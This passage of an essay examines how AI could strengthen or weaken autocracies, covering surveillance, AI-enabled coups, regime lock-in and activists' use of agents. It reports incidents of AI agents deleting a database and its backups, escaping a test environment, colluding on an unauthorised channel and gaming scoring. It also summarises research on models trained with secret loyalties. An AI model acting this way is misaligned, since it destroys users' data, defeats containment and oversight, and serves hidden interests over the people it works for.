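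The national leadership has since tried again. In January 2025 Xi called for better tools against corruption, and the party's disciplinary commission endorsed the use of big data. The Standard's *China enlists AI to sniff out corruption in public bidding* reports that investigators in Zhejiang province detained an administrator of state assets that month after AI flagged several public tenders. He had taken bribes to pass on to the people judging the bids. A local official said there were too many tenders for people to check them all. Officials may find this system easier to tolerate because it examines tenders rather than the private lives of all officials.

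Corruption is also easier to detect than disloyalty. A bribe often leaves a trace in a bank account, and software can learn from thousands of old cases. Few generals have attempted a coup, and those who are thinking about one may not have done anything unusual yet. A ruler may even prefer officials who steal, because he can threaten to prosecute them if they turn against him.

### Replacing officials, and relying on engineers

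AI can most easily replace people whose jobs consist of reading or writing. In March 2022 Marina Ovsyannikova, an editor at Russia's Channel One, ran onto the set of the evening news with a sign telling viewers that the station was lying about the war in Ukraine. An AI anchor will never protest like this. Margarita Simonyan, who runs the Russian network RT, later said that some of its anchors were AI creations, and pointed out that they need no salary and that nobody will arrest them.

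Governments have much bigger plans for automating the work of officials. Russia's digital development minister has said that AI could replace about half of the country's officials, a scale similar to the United Arab Emirates' plan for AI agents. These announcements are better evidence of what rulers want than of what AI can do.

Gunitsky and Schneier's main objection is that automation makes a ruler depend on different people rather than on no one. Engineers and data scientists have to build, maintain and retrain AI systems. A ruler usually can't judge this technical work, so he has replaced many subordinates he partly understands with a few he doesn't. Gunitsky and Schneier call these engineers "digital praetorians", after the Roman guards who protected emperors and later helped to choose them.

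Such engineers could influence which threats the ruler hears about and whom the police arrest. During a revolt, they could make a deal with the rebels, delay alerts by a few hours and let a face recognition system fail. When the mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin marched on Moscow in 2023, Vladimir Putin relied on his security services to tell him what was happening. A future ruler might rely on a dashboard and have no quick way to check whether it was wrong.

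Gunitsky's evidence that rulers already fear losing such people comes from Russia. When IT specialists began leaving after the invasion of Ukraine, the government deferred their conscription, subsidised their mortgages and exempted their companies from taxes. It later excused IT workers from mobilisation. These concessions show that the workers were hard to replace, but not that they had political power. Russia also needed them for banks, factories and the war, and there is no known case of engineers using a surveillance system to bring down a ruler.

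A ruler could also limit what any one engineer can do. Suppose 20 engineers have access to a system and each has a 1 percent chance of betraying the ruler in a given year. If one traitor can disable the system, the chance of sabotage is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 percent. If any important change requires three engineers to agree, the chance falls to about 0.1 percent, assuming they decide independently. Engineers who work together could conspire, so the real figure would be higher. The ruler also has to trust whoever controls the permissions.

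In *Strong economies, strongman leaders* (2026), the political scientist José Kaire suggests that the new technical elite might even strengthen the ruler. His example is China, where a close ally of Xi leads the commission that oversees science and technology. The government promotes AI companies that share Xi's priorities and disciplines more independent entrepreneurs. People who owe their success to the ruler could support him against established party officials and generals. Kaire says it's too early to know how far this has gone. The argument also doesn't apply to countries that rent their AI, since the engineers work for a foreign company.

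*AI as Social Technology*, by Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi (2026) for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that even human-level AI does not promise a bureaucracy without people. They see language models as another way of organising relations between people, like markets or bureaucracies, and expect them to be just as messy. That seems right about the systems governments use today, which replace some people but need others, such as the engineers. But they also reject the idea that AI models are on their way to becoming agents, which is harder to defend now that companies use them as agents.

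### The last mile

Even perfect monitoring only gives a ruler information. *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (Lian, 2026) argues that autocrats still depend on coercion, and that the people who carry it out can shirk, defect or disobey. The "last mile" is the step between identifying a protester and getting an officer to arrest her. For example, Iran's cameras could identify women who broke the dress code, but the government still needed armed men to put down the uprising of January 2026.

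A ruler could respond by monitoring the enforcers too. Chen mentions a system in Guizhou province that tracks the movements of every police officer. This should work well against an officer who skips a patrol, because the ruler has plenty of other officers to punish him. It works much less well if most of a unit refuses to fire on a crowd. The ruler would know who had disobeyed, but he would need another unit to arrest them, and its members might have the same doubts. Monitoring might still prevent such a refusal by catching the first few officers who discuss it, who in Granovetter's terms have the lowest thresholds.

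Civil servants are more vulnerable because they usually resist alone or in small groups. They can delay an order, leak it to a journalist or quietly fail to cooperate. Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, argues that such resistance helps democracies withstand leaders who abuse their power. It works because politicians can't fully observe what officials believe or do. AI can combine previously separate records, which makes it easier to find and punish officials a leader considers disloyal. Nagawa therefore wants stronger legal protection for civil servants.

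Officials' freedom to resist orders can also do harm. The freedom that lets an official delay an illegal order also lets one delay an elected government's lawful policy, and it let local officials in China get rid of Zero Trust. Better monitoring would be less worrying if courts and independent inspectors controlled it, rather than the leader it might help.

The United States shows that democracies have many of the same tools. *It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) cites reports that Elon Musk's cost-cutting team was running sensitive government data through AI to decide which spending to cut, while the government encouraged tens of thousands of federal employees to resign. By April 2026 the federal government listed 3,611 active or planned uses of AI, 70 percent more than in the last year of the Biden administration, according to an article in Schneier's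 *Essays* (2026). Most of these uses may have nothing to do with controlling officials.

### AI-enabled coups

Gunitsky and Lian both assume that AI will continue to need people. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, considers what would happen if it didn't. The paper is about future systems that are better than the best human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, hacking and planning strategy, and that can also control robots able to replace soldiers.

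Their argument starts from the fact that even dictators need other people's cooperation. Armies need soldiers, governments need civil servants, and economies need workers. A leader who wants to seize power has to persuade enough of them to help, and many coups never happen because the soldiers would refuse. If AI did these people's jobs, the leader would only need systems that followed his orders.

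Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways in which a few people could gain this kind of control:

- **Open loyalty to a leader.** A head of state could insist that military AI obey him as commander-in-chief. If a war were approaching, the armed forces might deploy it before anyone had settled what it should do when his orders were illegal.
- **Secret loyalty.** Someone at an AI company could train a system to serve that person's interests while appearing to serve its users. If the company used AI to build its next models, the hidden loyalty could pass from one generation to the next and eventually into military systems.
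- **Exclusive access.** The head of an AI company or a government might have far better AI than anyone else. They could use it to hack an army's robots, design new weapons, or plan a more conventional takeover.

A small force of robots might be enough to carry out a coup, since coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the rest of the armed forces stayed out of the way.

Forethought considers this a danger to democracies as well as autocracies. Mature democracies rarely have coups, partly because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Robots would have no such loyalty unless someone built it into them.

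But secret loyalties could also be used against a dictator. They would make Gunitsky's engineers far more dangerous, because an engineer who could build one into the palace's security system could do more than delay a few alerts. Automating the army would make a dictator safer from his generals only if he could verify what the software would do. Even if such a coup succeeded, it might only replace one dictator with another.

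### Could a dictatorship last forever?

Dictatorships change partly because dictators die. In 2008 the economist Bryan Caplan argued in *The Totalitarian Threat* that the most extreme regimes had trouble surviving a change of leader. Stalin's and Mao's successors were both less extreme. Caplan worried that new technology could solve the succession problem for a future regime, and that a world government would remove foreign rivals and examples of a better life elsewhere.

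Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman developed the idea in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022). A ruler's goals usually become distorted as he ages, dies and leaves power to people who want something else. AI systems could store a detailed digital record of those goals in many places and use error correction to repair any damage. Other AI systems could then govern according to the record. If one of them began to behave differently, the others could compare it with an earlier version and restore it. These systems would not age or defect. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that if the world's main economic and military powers set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could last for at least millions of years.

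This argument is about what is technically possible and is not a forecast. Holden Karnofsky also argued that AI could make societies stable for billions of years, but he listed this among the weakest points of his case in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*.

To become permanent, a regime would need a much lower risk of collapse than regimes had between 2001 and 2017. At the average yearly risk in that period, 3.7 percent, a regime has about a 2 percent chance of lasting a century. To have an even chance of lasting a thousand years, it would need a yearly risk of about 0.07 percent, roughly 50 times lower.

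Removing disloyal insiders would still leave a dictator exposed to other threats. By Svolik's data on how leaders lost power, preventing every removal by insiders would cut the risk by about two-thirds. Also preventing popular uprisings and resignations under public pressure would cut it to about an eighth of its original level. Stopping all assassins too would leave only foreign intervention, which accounted for about one removal in 19. These figures are only a rough guide because they cover leaders rather than regimes. But they suggest that AI could make dictators much safer, though it would not make any regime permanent unless it also protected the regime from other countries.

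### How much of this is true in late 2026?

A ruler who could do without people would need four things:

1. AI systems that reliably obey him.
2. Machines that can use physical force without people.
3. No rival with equally good AI.
4. Income that does not depend on his citizens.

Current AI systems are not reliably obedient, which would alarm a dictator who used them as subordinates. Schneier and Barath Raghavan recount that in April 2026 an AI agent ran into trouble with a routine task and deleted a company's database and all its backups. In July, OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The independent evaluator METR later found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had been communicating on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

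But disobedience of this kind would do little to help his citizens. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. Nothing in the July incident suggests that a disobedient AI would spare a crowd for the kind of personal reasons that moved some Serbian police in 2000. Copies of one model may also share the same flaws, so a trick that worked on one robot could work on the whole army, which would help a rival or a hacker more than an unarmed crowd.

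Machines are furthest from replacing people in the use of physical force. Armies already use drones to kill, but people still supply and repair them, and no government can arrest thousands of protesters with robots alone. Forethought cites an estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1, but it also says robots need significant technical progress before they can match people at all tasks. Rulers may not need to wait for robots that capable. A ruler short of willing men might bring in a few thousand armed machines, as Iran's government brought in foreign militias in January 2026.

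Rivals with similar AI still exist, and leads have been short. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not release its Claude Mythos Preview model to the public because the model was so good at finding security flaws. Schneier reports that by early May the UK's AI Security Institute had found comparable abilities in OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was already publicly available. Forethought argues that leads will grow once AI can do most AI research, because whoever gets there first could then improve faster than everyone else. This had not happened by the spring of 2026, but it still could.

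A rival foreign government with equally good AI could stop a dictator from dominating the world, but it might have no interest in freeing his citizens. For them, the gap between the dictator's AI and their own would matter more.

Oil revenue already lets some rulers pay their soldiers without taxing many people. But Muammar Gaddafi fell in 2011 despite Libya's oil, and a strike by Iranian oil workers in 1978 helped bring down the shah. If AI ran the oil fields and the rest of the economy, workers could lose the power to strike. *Democracy Dies in Data Centers*, an article in a Georgetown University journal, predicts that replacing human labour will concentrate wealth in a few hands and increase differences in power. In 2026, though, every large autocracy still needs millions of workers, and some of the most ambitious plans to replace them are for offices rather than oil fields.

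### Can AI companies refuse?

If AI takes over the work of people who could refuse orders, the companies that make it might refuse instead. A company could train its models not to help with a coup, or forbid a government from using them for certain purposes. The main test of this so far took place in a democracy.

Anthropic was the only AI company working on the US military's classified systems when it clashed with the Pentagon in early 2026. It wanted assurances that the military would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

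The courts have disagreed about this. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a federal court in California found in August that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for what Anthropic had said. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

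The government's concern has some basis. Forethought considers the leaders of AI companies the people most likely to insert secret loyalties into models, and an army has good reason to worry about a supplier that can change how its weapons behave. But a company that can't influence its models also can't stop a government from misusing them. Forethought's proposals try to address both dangers. Outside experts would audit models for secret loyalties, and governments would buy military AI from several suppliers. Models would follow the law even when a leader told them not to, and no single person could direct enough military AI to stage a coup.

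One company's refusal is a weak check, because a government can look for another supplier. Anthropic's condition on mass surveillance also protected only Americans. The company was able to challenge the government in court and won at least one ruling, which a company in China could hardly expect to do. Foreign autocrats may not need a company's permission, because they can retrain an open-weight model to stop refusing.

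## Could AI help the opponents of autocracy?

AI can help a small opposition group do research, programming and paperwork that it could not otherwise afford. Activists already use AI this way, but there is much less evidence that it has weakened any ruler. Opponents probably gain most from jobs they can finish, such as searching leaked files and publishing what they find. When the two sides compete directly, governments gain more because governments have more data, more computing power and the police.

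### Old hopes and a new one

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, gave the best-known statement of the new optimism in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He saw "a good chance free information really does undermine authoritarianism", as long as rulers can't censor it. He thought uncensored AI could also give people "powerful tools for undermining repressive governments". He hoped democracies might supply information and AI services that autocracies lacked the technical means to block or monitor.

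Most of this repeats what optimists said about the internet. The hope for free information is the old claim about information with the added condition that it be uncensored. The condition makes the claim more accurate, since Guriev and colleagues found that 3G reduced approval of governments only where the internet was uncensored. But the hope then depends on whether rulers can censor AI, and the idea of a channel they can't block goes back to Barlow and Negroponte. In a commentary on the essay, North (2025) objects that authoritarian governments are good at controlling airwaves and handsets, and sees no obvious way for Western AI to get past them. Satellite internet is the most plausible way, though governments have begun to shut that down too.

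The openness dilemma has also returned. "AI Is Bound to Subvert Communism", a Wall Street Journal essay by Cameron Berg, who directs a nonprofit that studies AI cognition, applies it to China. As Lukianoff and Thierer summarise the essay, China wants world-class AI but also wants to control what people can ask, and better systems encourage people to test claims and notice contradictions. So far the conflict looks mild, since Chinese companies have built strong models that still refuse to answer political questions.

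Genetic Literacy Project's *Digital freedom* (2026) argues that the Great Firewall worked by controlling websites, search results and social media, whereas with a chatbot "the subversion happens inside private conversations". These conversations are more private than a public forum, but they usually pass through a company's servers, where the company can filter them. They also don't show people how many others agree with them.

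AI offers a new hope because agents can do some of the work of opposition, such as writing reports and building websites. The internet helped dissidents reach other people, but those people still had to do the work themselves.

By 2026 Amodei was more worried. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he argues that AI could free rulers from relying on people who might refuse cruel orders, and could identify everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so. He also doubts that a balance of power between countries would protect their citizens, because several governments might each use advanced AI to repress their own people, who would have no advanced AI to defend themselves with.

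In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei said that the earlier hope that social media and the internet would dissolve authoritarian power had turned out to be wrong. But he still wondered whether to "try again with the knowledge of how many things could go wrong". He suggested that perhaps everyone in an autocracy could have an AI model that defended them from surveillance, and that the ruler could not take it away without losing power. "I don't know if it would work," he said, "but it's worth a try."

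This plan works only if the openness dilemma holds. A ruler will tolerate private AI only if banning it would harm his rule more than allowing it. Since businesses can use AI through licensed companies, most rulers could probably ban private AI and keep much of the economic benefit.

### What activists use it for

The Human Rights Foundation (HRF), an American nonprofit, spent its first years of work on AI mainly investigating how dictators used it. That changed in late January 2026, when OpenClaw became popular. This free program lets people run a personal agent on whichever model they choose. According to HRF's *How AI Agents Are Empowering Human-Rights Defenders* (2026), the group then set up an "Agent Camp" to train activists, and in June it gave dissidents several hours on its machines at a conference in Oslo. HRF reports that dissidents can now build in minutes or hours, for $10 or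 $100, what used to take weeks or months and cost $10,000 or $100,000.

This is good evidence that activists use AI agents. But HRF is describing its own programme, and it reports no case in which an agent exposed an official, freed a prisoner or brought more people to a protest.

The evidence that exposing corruption has an effect is better, although it predates today's models. More than 300 journalists spent roughly a year investigating the leak of about 11.5 million documents behind the Panama Papers of 2016. Guriev and colleagues found that where people had 3G, such scandals did more to convince them that their government was corrupt. If each document averages 1,000 tokens, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash could read the whole leak and write 50 tokens about each document for around $2,000. Journalists would still have to check the important documents, find the people named in them and give those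 people a chance to reply. AI therefore makes one part of a proven method much cheaper, which is a good reason to expect some effect.

Satellite images have a similar advantage, because a government can't stop a foreigner from photographing a prison from space. Such images helped outsiders find the camps in Xinjiang before language models were widely available, and software can now search far larger areas for new walls and buildings. Exposing the camps led to foreign sanctions on Chinese officials but did not end mass imprisonment in Xinjiang.

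Translation is probably the easiest benefit to obtain. An exile group can use AI to translate a prisoner's testimony into 20 languages in an afternoon, but people may not read it. In Truex's interview *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, the political scientist Jennifer Pan, who studied both Chinese censors and Chinese chatbots, points out that AI makes producing information almost free while people's attention stays limited.

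Margaret Roberts, interviewed alongside Pan, raises the possibility that someone suing a local government in China could use AI to search millions of official documents for evidence. This would help only if a judge were willing to rule against the officials, which is more likely in a dispute over a demolished house than in the trial of a dissident.

HRF proposes an "organizational brain" to help groups organise. Its example is a democracy group in Turkey with 20 employees. An AI system would take in transcripts of staff meetings, weekly updates and chat messages, then draft reports for donors or answer the director's questions about what the group had achieved. This could save days of work. It would also put the group's plans and contacts in one place, so police who seized one laptop might learn what they would otherwise have had to interrogate all 20 employees to find out.

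Some of the most useful tools for activists don't depend on language models. George and Klaus (2026), in *AI and Democracy*, list projects led by civil society, including Amnesty International's Mobile Verification Toolkit, which checks phones for traces of known spyware, and the work of Doublethink Lab, which maps Chinese propaganda. George and Klaus think projects led by governments or technology companies tend to have larger and more immediate effects because they have more resources.

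### Who gains more from the same model?

HRF argues that activists may gain more from AI than rulers do. Dictators already have public relations firms, designers, banks and investigators, while dissidents usually have none of these, so an AI that can do all these jobs helps dissidents more.

This argument is convincing for jobs of a fixed size. AI lets a group with no researchers search a leak of 11 million documents, which it couldn't do otherwise. The government may have 1,000 researchers and better software, but it can't use them to take back a document that newspapers abroad have already published. The government can only try to keep its own citizens from reading it.

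The argument is weaker when each side is trying to beat the other. Suppose ten activists are hiding from 1,000 police analysts, and AI makes everyone five times as productive. The police still have 100 times the activists' capacity. They can also buy more computing power, which would widen the gap. Amodei similarly thinks that defences against drones, hacking and propaganda will work only for people whose AI is about as powerful as the attacker's.

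A government can also learn more than an activist from the same model because it has more data. It can give the model bank records, camera footage and everybody's phone calls, while an activist has only public information and the occasional leak. The government can then send the police to act on what it learns, whereas a citizen who discovers that a minister is stealing still has to persuade other people to act.

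A ruler may not need good AI to keep power. Patel suggested to Amodei that North Korea could do it with AI "much worse than everybody else's". If so, giving citizens a better model than the government's would not be enough to free them.

Low prices don't clearly help the poorer side either. Feldstein and Joshi note that in 2021 only a few states, led by China, made much use of AI for repression, and that falling prices have since made it available to governments with less money and skill. Pan wonders whether governments will struggle to sort through the extra text that AI produces. But at DeepSeek's prices, writing a token costs four times as much as reading one, so activists who tried to overwhelm the censors with machine-written messages would spend more than the censors.

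AI might help opponents more by letting them work in smaller groups. Roberts suggests that AI agents could do some of the work of civil society, which the Chinese government has largely crushed, without people having to meet in person. If each member of a group has a 2 percent chance of being an informer, a group of 30 has a 45 percent chance of containing at least one, while a group of three has a 6 percent chance. Three people with good agents might do the work of 30 with much less risk of betrayal.

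But protests and strikes still need large numbers of people, and meetings are one of the ways they learn to trust each other. Tufekci's work on movements that grow quickly with little organisation suggests that leaving the planning to AI agents might help a movement fill a square even faster but make it even harder to organise a strike a month later. An agent that drew on records of hundreds of past campaigns might, though, warn its users of this danger.

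### Who can switch it off?

Dissidents who use a company's model depend on that company. It can read what they type, close their accounts or obey a government order to do either. When the US government restricted two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, the company suspended both for everyone, including any dissidents who relied on them. OpenAI and Anthropic also do not offer their chatbots in China.

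HRF and its partner company, Finite, let activists choose between a leading commercial model, whose maker can read their prompts, and a model inside a "trusted execution environment". This is a sealed part of a computer's hardware that keeps the machine's operator from seeing the data it is processing. HRF compares it to Signal, the messaging app whose operator cannot read users' messages. The seal doesn't protect activists if their phone has spyware on it or the police make them unlock it. An internet provider may also be able to see that someone is connecting to the service, which could be enough to attract attention.

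Suppliers of open-weight models can't cut people off from them, which is why HRF considers these models essential, though police forces can download them too. HRF reports that the gap between open and closed models is closing rapidly, and argues that the latest open models are all an activist needs. But those models need far more memory than a phone has, so most people would have to rent a server to use one. HRF reports that by May 2026 a phone could run a simple chatbot, but one much less capable than those models.

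The government may also shut down the network. A model that runs on the phone itself would still work during a shutdown like Iran's, and could explain how to treat a wound or describe the law on detention, but it could not tell the user where the crowd was. Agents would lose even more of their usefulness, because most of their tasks involve websites and messages. A ruler who can turn off the internet can therefore remove most of the help AI offers in organising a protest.

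### Who learns faster?

Many people who studied the internet concluded that citizens gained first and governments caught up. The evidence partly supports this. Kuznetsova and Tolbert found that growing internet use was associated with more protests outside democracies until 2010, but not afterwards. The social network VK helped Russians protest in 2011, when the Kremlin took the internet less seriously than it later did. But the success rate of nonviolent campaigns began to fall in about 2001, so governments' mastery of social media can't have started the decline.

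China tightened control over language models much faster than it had over social media. Censors deleted Weibo posts from the start, but the site had been open for four years before Chinese courts began to threaten prison for false posts that spread widely. China blocked ChatGPT about three months after its launch and had rules for domestic chatbots within nine months. Companies must now register these chatbots before releasing them, so no new Chinese chatbot is legally available before it is regulated.

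How long a government takes to adapt could matter a lot. Suppose a new technology doubles an autocracy's yearly risk of collapse from the average of 3.7 percent to 7.4 percent until the government adapts. If adapting takes four years, the risk of collapse over that period rises from 14 to 26 percent. If it takes nine months, the risk over that period rises only from about 3 to 6 percent. Suppose the government also learns enough to halve its original risk from then on. After the four-year delay, it would take about eight more years for the regime's overall chance of survival to become as high as if the technology had never existed, compared with about a year and a half after the nine-month delay. The doubling and halving are invented, but the example shows why a short head start may help citizens little.

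In the opposite story, governments start ahead and citizens learn, which fits cameras better than phones. Chinese police were buying facial recognition years before ordinary people had chatbots, and HRF recalls that as recently as 2024, AI seemed to help dictators and hurt dissidents. People adapt to surveillance, which may be one reason detentions rose only temporarily after Chinese counties installed street cameras. Pan saw many women in China wearing sun masks that hid most of their faces. She thinks they wore them mostly for their looks, but the masks also defeat cameras.

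Roberts describes this as a game of cat and mouse that can escalate, because each successful evasion gives the government a reason to watch people more closely. AI may let activists move faster than the government, since an activist can try a new model on the day it comes out, while a police department may need a budget and a contract first. HRF went from studying dictators' AI to training dissidents in a few months. But this speed helps only if activists can get the model and are still free when the police catch up.

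### Attempts to tilt the balance

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes rules that would give citizens some protection against their own governments. Anyone facing legal or regulatory action would have a right to AI at least as capable as the AI officials were using against them. The government would be barred from getting around privacy law by buying Americans' data in bulk from private companies, and from using fully autonomous weapons at home. These rules depend on courts that can overrule the government, so they might help keep a democracy from becoming an autocracy but would do little for people already living in one.

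To deal with autocracies, Amodei wants a coalition of democracies that shares chips and the benefits of AI among its members and denies advanced chips to its adversaries. Countries would have to reject AI-powered repression to join. In *The Adolescence of Technology* he also proposes treating some uses of powerful AI, such as large-scale surveillance, as crimes against humanity, and wants democracies' intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". That last idea could harm local activists, because rulers already tend to accuse them of working for foreign spies.

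Chip controls also conflict with HRF's strategy. They leave the Chinese government with less computing power for surveillance, but they also slow the Chinese companies that make the best open-weight models, and HRF wants activists everywhere to have those models. Amodei's company competes with those Chinese firms, so it also has a commercial interest in the controls. Whether the controls do more to help or hurt activists probably depends on the country. A dissident in China may benefit if the police have fewer chips, while one in Venezuela may benefit more from a free model that nobody can take away.

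Other measures are less ambitious and easier to carry out. Carrozza and colleagues want clearer international rules on when governments may use facial recognition, and pressure on the companies that sell surveillance systems. They also warn democracies against abandoning dissidents on the assumption that AI has made autocrats all-powerful. American AI companies could start by ending the refusals to criticise repressive governments that the Oversight Board found in their products, which would not require a treaty or a new law.
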